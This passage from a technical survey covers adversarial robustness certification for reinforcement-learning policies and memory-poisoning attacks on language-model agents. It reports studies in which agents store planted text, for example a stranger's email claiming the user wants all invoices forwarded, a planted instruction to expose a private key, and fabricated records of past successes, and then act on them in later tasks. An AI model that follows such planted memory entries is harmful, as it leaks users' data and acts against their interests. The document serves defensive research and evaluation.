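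Unlike a classifier's output, an agent's action affects its next input. Bound propagation can still certify an agent along a recorded episode if the agent has a finite set of actions. If no permitted report can change the first action, the second true state is the same as in the recording. If no permitted sequence of reports can change the second action either, the third state is the same, and so on to the end. This covers adversaries with memory, because it covers every permitted sequence. But the argument fails at the first action that could change, and the certificate applies only to that episode, with its particular random events.

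With continuous actions, small changes are almost unavoidable. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, warn that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe as small errors accumulate. Their table of verification methods lists only two that work on recurrent networks, and both check one decision at a time.

### Reachability of the closed loop

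Reachability analysis can track the environment and the agent together. It starts with a set of possible pairs of the environment's true state and the agent's hidden state. It then computes which pairs are possible one step later, given every permitted report, the resulting actions and the environment's dynamics. This requires a model of the environment. Unlike bound propagation along a recorded episode, reachability analysis can certify an agent whose actions change under attack, provided the changes never lead to an unsafe state.

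The bounds for the drone with memory can loosen over time. If the adversary can shift every report by up to 1 m, an exact calculation shows that the drone never gets more than 1 m from the mark. An analysis with separate intervals for position and memory ignores the connection between them, so its bound on the drone's position grows by about 9 cm per step and reaches 9 m after 100 steps. Marzari and colleagues describe the same problem in a leading method for feedforward policies, which becomes more conservative as the horizon grows. Splitting the set of states into smaller pieces tightens the bounds but takes more computation.

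Marzari and Marchesini review several ways to verify recurrent networks. One copies the network for every step to form a large feedforward network, but the computation needed to check it grows exponentially with the number of steps. Another looks for a set of hidden states that the network can never leave. Such a set would let the check cover any number of steps, but it is hard to find and often too large to be useful. A third converts the network into a finite-state machine by dividing the hidden state into cells. If the hidden state has 64 numbers, dividing each into ten intervals would produce 10⁶⁴ cells.

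Marzari and Marchesini's method, RNN-ProVe, gives a probability instead of a worst-case guarantee. It runs the policy to collect hidden states and trains a classifier to recognise which ones can occur in a given situation. It then samples from those states and estimates the share that lead to an unwanted action. They prove that calculating this share exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. About 18,400 independent samples are enough to estimate it to within one percentage point with 95% confidence.

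This estimate is useful for hidden states that arise in normal operation, but it is a poor guide to the risk from an adversary. If 0.1% of hidden states lead to a crash, an adversary may be able to produce one of them every time. The adversary may also produce hidden states that never occurred in the runs used to train the classifier.

### Smoothing and guarantees on total return

Kumar and colleagues avoid the hidden state altogether. Their method, policy smoothing, adds fresh random noise to every observation before the agent uses it. The noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The adversary has a budget B for the whole episode: if it changes the observations by vectors of length e₁, e₂, …, then √(e₁² + e₂² + …) can't exceed B. If the agent achieves some result with probability at least p when nobody attacks, such as a return above 100, then under any attack within the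 budget it still achieves that result with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

| Probability without attack | Guaranteed if B = σ/2 | Guaranteed if B = σ | Guaranteed if B = 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 61% | 24% |
| 99% | 97% | 91% | 63% |

The noise makes an attacked observation hard to distinguish from a clean one, so the attack can shift the probabilities only by a limited amount. The proof holds even if the agent and the environment depend on the full history, so it covers recurrent policies. The adversary may also use the full history, but it can't know the noise the agent is about to add. Kumar and colleagues prove that no better formula is possible without further assumptions, because in some one-step tasks an adversary can do exactly as much damage as the formula allows.

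A tester runs the smoothed agent many times and applies the formula to the spread of returns. Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 episodes per setting and 95% confidence. This took about an hour for one-round Pong, which lasts about 100 steps. Their agents acted on single frames or short stacks of frames, so the experiments didn't include a recurrent network. On one-round Pong and CartPole, the smoothed agents' guaranteed return was higher than the return ordinary agents achieved under attack.

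The certificate failed on full games of Pong, which continue until one side scores 21 goals. Kumar and colleagues explain that the formula has to allow for tasks in which one false observation ruins everything that follows. In Pong, each round is almost a fresh start, so a real adversary has to use part of its budget on every one. The budget needed for a given amount of damage grows with the square root of the number of rounds, but the noise the agent can tolerate does not.

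The same square root makes smoothing a poor fit for the SA-MDP, where the adversary gets a new allowance at every step. On Hopper, the adversary could shift each of 11 numbers by up to 0.075 per step, which adds up to a budget of 0.075 × √11,000 ≈ 7.9 over 1,000 steps. Even the modest guarantees in the "B = σ" column would require noise with a standard deviation of 7.9, which is 105 times the largest change the adversary can make to any one number in a step.

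Later work has extended the method without removing the limit on the total budget. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers other measures of attack size and confirms that too much noise lowers the agent's return. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) applies the formula to percentiles. If B = σ, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the return without one. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains policies whose guarantees hold under larger attacks. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) certifies an exponential, risk-sensitive measure of return, again with one budget for the whole episode.

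Kumar and colleagues also attacked their smoothed agents, which did much better than the certificates guaranteed. They couldn't tell whether the certificates were too cautious or the attack was too weak. Like the SA-MDP, their guarantee assumes that the adversary can't edit observations already in the agent's memory.

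## Language-model agents that store what they read

A language-model agent calls tools, such as a web search or an email account, and reads the text they return. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, and a new task usually starts without the text of earlier ones. Many agents therefore save notes, summaries or past cases in a lasting store and retrieve them later. The store serves the same purpose as an LSTM's hidden state but consists of separate entries in ordinary language.

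### Reading, writing, retrieving and acting

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe these agents with two operations. Let M(t) be the store after task t. When the request x(t) arrives, the agent retrieves

c(t) = ρ(M(t−1), x(t))

where ρ is the system's search for relevant entries. The agent acts with these entries in view. When the task ends, it updates the store:

M(t) = U(M(t−1), τ(t))

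Here τ(t) is the record of the task, including what the agent read, and U may copy text, extract facts or merge new material into old entries.

Suppose an email from a stranger says that the user wants all invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might forward one invoice, but an agent that stores what it reads may record the claim as a user preference, retrieve it whenever an invoice comes up, and forward them all. By then the email is no longer in the agent's context, and the stored entry may not include the source of the preference.

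A false entry differs from a corrupted hidden state in three ways. Its wording doesn't weaken with time, so it can have its full effect long after the attack, like the latch that one false reading could flip. It usually does nothing until the agent retrieves it for a similar task, so a test that covers only the next few tasks can miss it. And a person can read and delete it, which is rarely possible with one false report mixed into an LSTM's hidden state.

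### One false tool result

Yang and colleagues measured how a single corrupted observation affects an agent's later tasks. The adversary could only add false text to one tool result in the first task of each sequence. The agent, running on GPT-5.6-Luna, then did ordinary office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The 93 sequences contained 802 tasks, 709 of which came after the false text. For each of five memory systems, the researchers counted the later tasks in which the agent did what the adversary wanted.

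| Memory system | Plain text | Text tuned to the memory system | Store already holding a long harmless history |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% |

The last column comes from longer sequences that mix the four kinds of task, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. But its rates were also lower than in the same mixed sequences without the history, which consisted of about 48 earlier conversations whose entries competed with the false one for retrieval. A low rate per task can still add up over a run. With Memora, the adversary succeeded at least once in 45% of the runs that included the history.

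Each task began with a fresh context, and the adversary altered no other tool result, so the false text could reach later tasks only through the store. These percentages therefore measure harm caused by having memory. However, every agent in the comparison had a memory store, so the experiment doesn't show how much memory helped with ordinary work.

In mixed sequences of up to 60 tasks, the adversary succeeded less often on tasks farther from the false text in four of the five systems, mostly because the agent retrieved the false content less often. The adversary's success rate against Letta stayed at about 15%, which fits its design, since a core section of its memory supplies the same content to every task.

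When the agent acted on a false entry, it could also store a record of that task, copying the false content into a new entry. Depending on the system, 18% to 40% of the retrievals that contained false content included some from these later entries with the plain text, and 37% to 63% did with the tuned text. Deleting the original entry would have left the copies in place.

### False facts without instructions

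The false text in that experiment gave the agent an instruction, whereas *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested plain false statements, such as a wrong number of playlists in a user's music account. The target was Aegis, a memory system that Karunanidhi's company makes, with Claude Sonnet 5 answering questions about a user's past conversations. The adversary knew the questions in advance and could add entries through an untrusted channel, but couldn't change existing ones. It added three false entries for each of 120 questions, which came to 1.2% of the store.

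The agent read 15 entries per question, including all three false ones, and its accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. An adversary that knows the question can word its entries to match it, so the share of false entries in the store is a poor measure of the danger.

In another of Karunanidhi's tests, the system retrieved none of the entries that held the answers, so the result roughly indicates how an agent without memory would do. Accuracy was 4%, and the agent nearly always said it didn't know. By this estimate, even corrupted memory gave higher accuracy than no memory. But a false answer can be worse than no answer. If the other 70% of answers given with corrupted memory were all false, that memory would be better than none only if the harm from a false answer was less than about 37% of the benefit from a correct one.

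The number of successful attacks can also be a misleading measure of harm. *From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (2026) compares ways of choosing which alterations to make to an agent's memory. Compared with a random choice, choosing the alterations most likely to succeed raised attack success by 17.8 percentage points but raised the extra loss relative to a clean memory by only 0.013. Choosing the alterations expected to do the most harm raised that loss by 0.100. Testers should therefore compare the agent's performance with a corrupted memory to its performance with a clean one, much as in the single-observation test for recurrent policies.

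### When stored experience protects the agent

In *The Envelope Layer*, Han (2026) ran the same agents with and without memory under attack. An outside agent sent a request that would have led to data theft, and Han counted how often the model complied. The model was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in four configurations of two agent programs, with 20 trials per configuration for each row below.

| What the agent remembered | Model went along with the request |
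|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.0% |
| An earlier attempt that failed | 6.2% |
| An earlier attempt that succeeded | 81.2% |
| One of each, in either order | 41.2% and 43.8% |

In this experiment, memory was either the best protection or the worst liability, depending on the outcome it recorded. Even a true record could do harm, because an agent that complied once and accurately noted that the task had succeeded would be more likely to comply again. In three of the configurations, which strongly labelled such messages as untrusted, a remembered success still raised compliance from 10%, 10% and 85% to 80%, 50% and 100%. Conflicting records brought compliance back to about the no-memory level in three configurations, but in the fourth it rose from 55% to 80% or 90%.

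Correct records can also crowd out false ones, as the long harmless histories did in *MemoryDojo*. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) attacked an agent that looks up hospital records and shares one store among all its users. The adversary, an ordinary user who could only send queries, tried to make the agent return one patient's data when asked about another. With an empty store, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B. With six correct records already in the store, two of them about the targeted patient, those rates fell to 6.67% and 0%. The test covered only one pair of patients and a store far smaller than a hospital's.

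The value of memory is easier to measure when there is no attacker. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) tested three models on household tasks, online shopping and simulated science experiments. The averages below cover all nine combinations of model and task.

| What the agent keeps between tasks | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Records of past tasks | 53.5% |
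| Rules drawn from past tasks | 49.0% |
| Both | 49.3% |
| Records, with temporary rules drawn for each task | 59.9% |

Keeping records beat having no memory in all nine combinations. Stored rules were less reliable. With Llama-4-Scout, ExpeL, an established method that stores rules, scored 7.2% on household tasks, while the agent without memory scored 29.3%. Stored mistakes harm an agent even when they are its own. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that a driving agent that saved its own runs did worse than one whose memory contained no errors.

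Han tested memory under attack, and Wang and colleagues tested it in ordinary work. Neither experiment tested the same agent in both conditions, so the results can't show whether the 13-point gain from stored records would outweigh the losses from an attack.

### Screening and recording where an entry came from

The obvious defence is to check text before storing it. Aegis does this in four stages, the last of which uses a language model to check for malicious content. In its strongest configuration, it caught 83% of the hidden instructions in one standard test set and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences that contained suspicious words. Two other detectors flagged 43% of those sentences. Yet Aegis rejected none of the 360 false facts. A filter that checks only the sentence itself cannot distinguish a wrong number of playlists from the right one.

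An agent can instead record the source of each entry and prefer entries from trusted sources. Aegis scores each entry by a weighted sum of its similarity to the question and its trust. At the standard weights, a false entry from an untrusted source could outrank a trusted one if its similarity was more than 0.175 higher. The false entries' similarity was 0.32 higher, and the defence made no measurable difference. Karunanidhi then more than doubled the weight on trust, which raised the similarity advantage a false entry needed to 0.544.

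| Test | Accuracy without trust ranking | Accuracy with the higher trust weight |
|---|---|---|
| False facts from untrusted sources | 30% | 48% |
| The same, plus harmless untrusted text | 32% | 70% |
| No attack, but the answers come from untrusted sources | 86% | 4% |

The 70% makes the defence look better than it is, because the harmless untrusted text never contained an answer and the ranking removed it as clutter. The last row shows how the defence can hurt performance when nobody attacks. The higher weight effectively banned untrusted entries, including the only ones that could answer the question. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many of the retrieved entries may come from untrusted sources, so that a few always get through, but has not tested this.

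A source label also has to remain attached when the entry is rewritten. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) argues that an adversary can transform both an entry's content and its recorded history, so neither should determine what the entry may cause the agent to do. It proposes using the entry's origin instead. In a related approach, *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) proposes using the lower of two trust scores, one based on the source and the other on the content. Confident wording then can't raise an untrusted entry's score above its source's score.

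### Cross-checking, expiry and review

The consistency checks for control tasks relied on known dynamics. Agents that store text seldom have a model of the dynamics, but they can compare entries with one another. *SMSR* (2026) combines signed entries with a vote. The signatures let the agent reject anything an unauthorised source wrote. For the vote, the agent answers several times, each time using a random part of its store, and gives the majority answer. In a test where the agent itself wrote the false entries, the defence cut attack success from 65.3% to 5.3%.

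The vote also makes it possible to certify an upper bound on the adversary's success rate. Suppose one of 20 entries is false and the agent answers five times, reading five random entries each time. The false entry appears in at least three of the five runs with probability 10.4%. If it can affect only the runs that include it, the adversary can't win the vote more often than that. *SMSR* gives the same bound for a store of 20 entries and reports a measured success rate of 8.0%.

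By the same arithmetic, a true fact recorded in only one entry will usually be missing from most of the five runs, and if those runs give another answer, the vote will reject the true fact. Cross-checking works best when true facts appear in several entries, but an adversary can exploit this by planting several false entries that agree.

Expiry limits how long a false entry can do harm. In *Forget to Improve* (2026), which studies small models running on users' own devices, false entries fell to a fifth of their initial level within three rounds, while genuine entries stayed. That system scores entries by usefulness and source. A simple age limit would also delete old but true information, as faster forgetting does in a recurrent policy. The results of Wang and colleagues suggest a simpler compromise. Their best agent kept its records but, after each task, discarded the rules it had drawn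 from them. This raised ordinary performance, but they didn't test it against an adversary.

A system can also review entries when the agent retrieves them, since the same advice may be safe in one task and harmful in another. *ExpGuard* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains a program to spot harmful entries by replaying tasks from a saved point, once with the original entry and once with a version that gives no advice. A language model rewrites the entries that the program flags, and the agent never receives those that still look risky. The table gives attack success, averaged over three sets of tasks.

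| Defence | Direct override of stored experience | Planted records of past successes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 58% |
| Classifier that looks for malicious instructions | 21% | 47% |
| Consensus check (A-MemGuard) | 22% | 16% |
| Review and rewriting by a language model | 19% | 27% |
| ExpGuard | 13% | 13% |

The classifier lost most of its effectiveness when the attack looked like ordinary experience, which agrees with Karunanidhi's result for false facts. All the defences raised success on the user's task, but these figures come from runs under attack and don't show how much the defences interfere with normal use. A separate test gives some indication of this. ExpGuard caught 69% to 76% of risky entries when it was set to flag 10% of harmless ones.

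### Finding a false entry and removing it

Agents that recognise a false entry don't always delete it. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) planted harmful instructions in files that the coding agents Claude Code and Codex read as guidance. In all ten runs, Claude Opus 4.7 refused an instruction to expose the user's private key but left the instruction in the file. GPT-5.2 removed it in all ten runs and GPT-5.5 in eight. Leaving the instruction for the user to decide on is cautious, but a weaker model may read the file next. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the instruction in 60% of first sessions and in every later session.

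Haiku's rate rose because it had put the harmful code into the project in its first session, then found the code in the next session and treated it as normal practice. Deleting the memory entry would not have removed that code. Wang and colleagues describe a similar loop inside the memory store, in which a false rule leads to bad actions, the agent records them, and it later draws the same false rule from the record. A proper clean-up therefore has to trace which entries and files came from the false entry, which is possible only if the agent recorded their origins.

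### Where the SA-MDP fits

The attack in *MemoryDojo* has much in common with an SA-MDP. The adversary changes an observation but not the environment, and the agent has a history-dependent policy whose memory is the store M. The strongest adversary would need to know both the true state and the contents of M, just as it needs to know the hidden state when it attacks an LSTM agent.

The main difficulty is defining the perturbation set B(s) for text. For a position sensor, B(s) can contain every reading within a known error, but text has no agreed equivalent. Changing "20 playlists" to "15 playlists" alters two characters and makes the answer wrong, while a complete rewording may leave the answer unchanged. If B(s) contained every possible text, the agent could learn nothing reliable from that source, and its guaranteed value would be whatever it could secure by ignoring the source.

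The SA-MDP also assumes that the adversary can't edit earlier observations or the agent's record of its own actions. Gadgil and colleagues violated the first part of this assumption by planting text directly in the agent's files. Planted records of past successes violate the second part, because they describe things the agent never did. An agent under attack could rely on its action record if that record were protected from such planting, so a designer should keep it in a separate log where outside text can't be written.

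A limit on the number of false entries is easier to state than a limit on their wording. The certificate in *SMSR* uses a limit on number and covers any text the adversary might write. It weakens with each false entry added, so its guarantee depends on signatures or some other control over who can write to the store.
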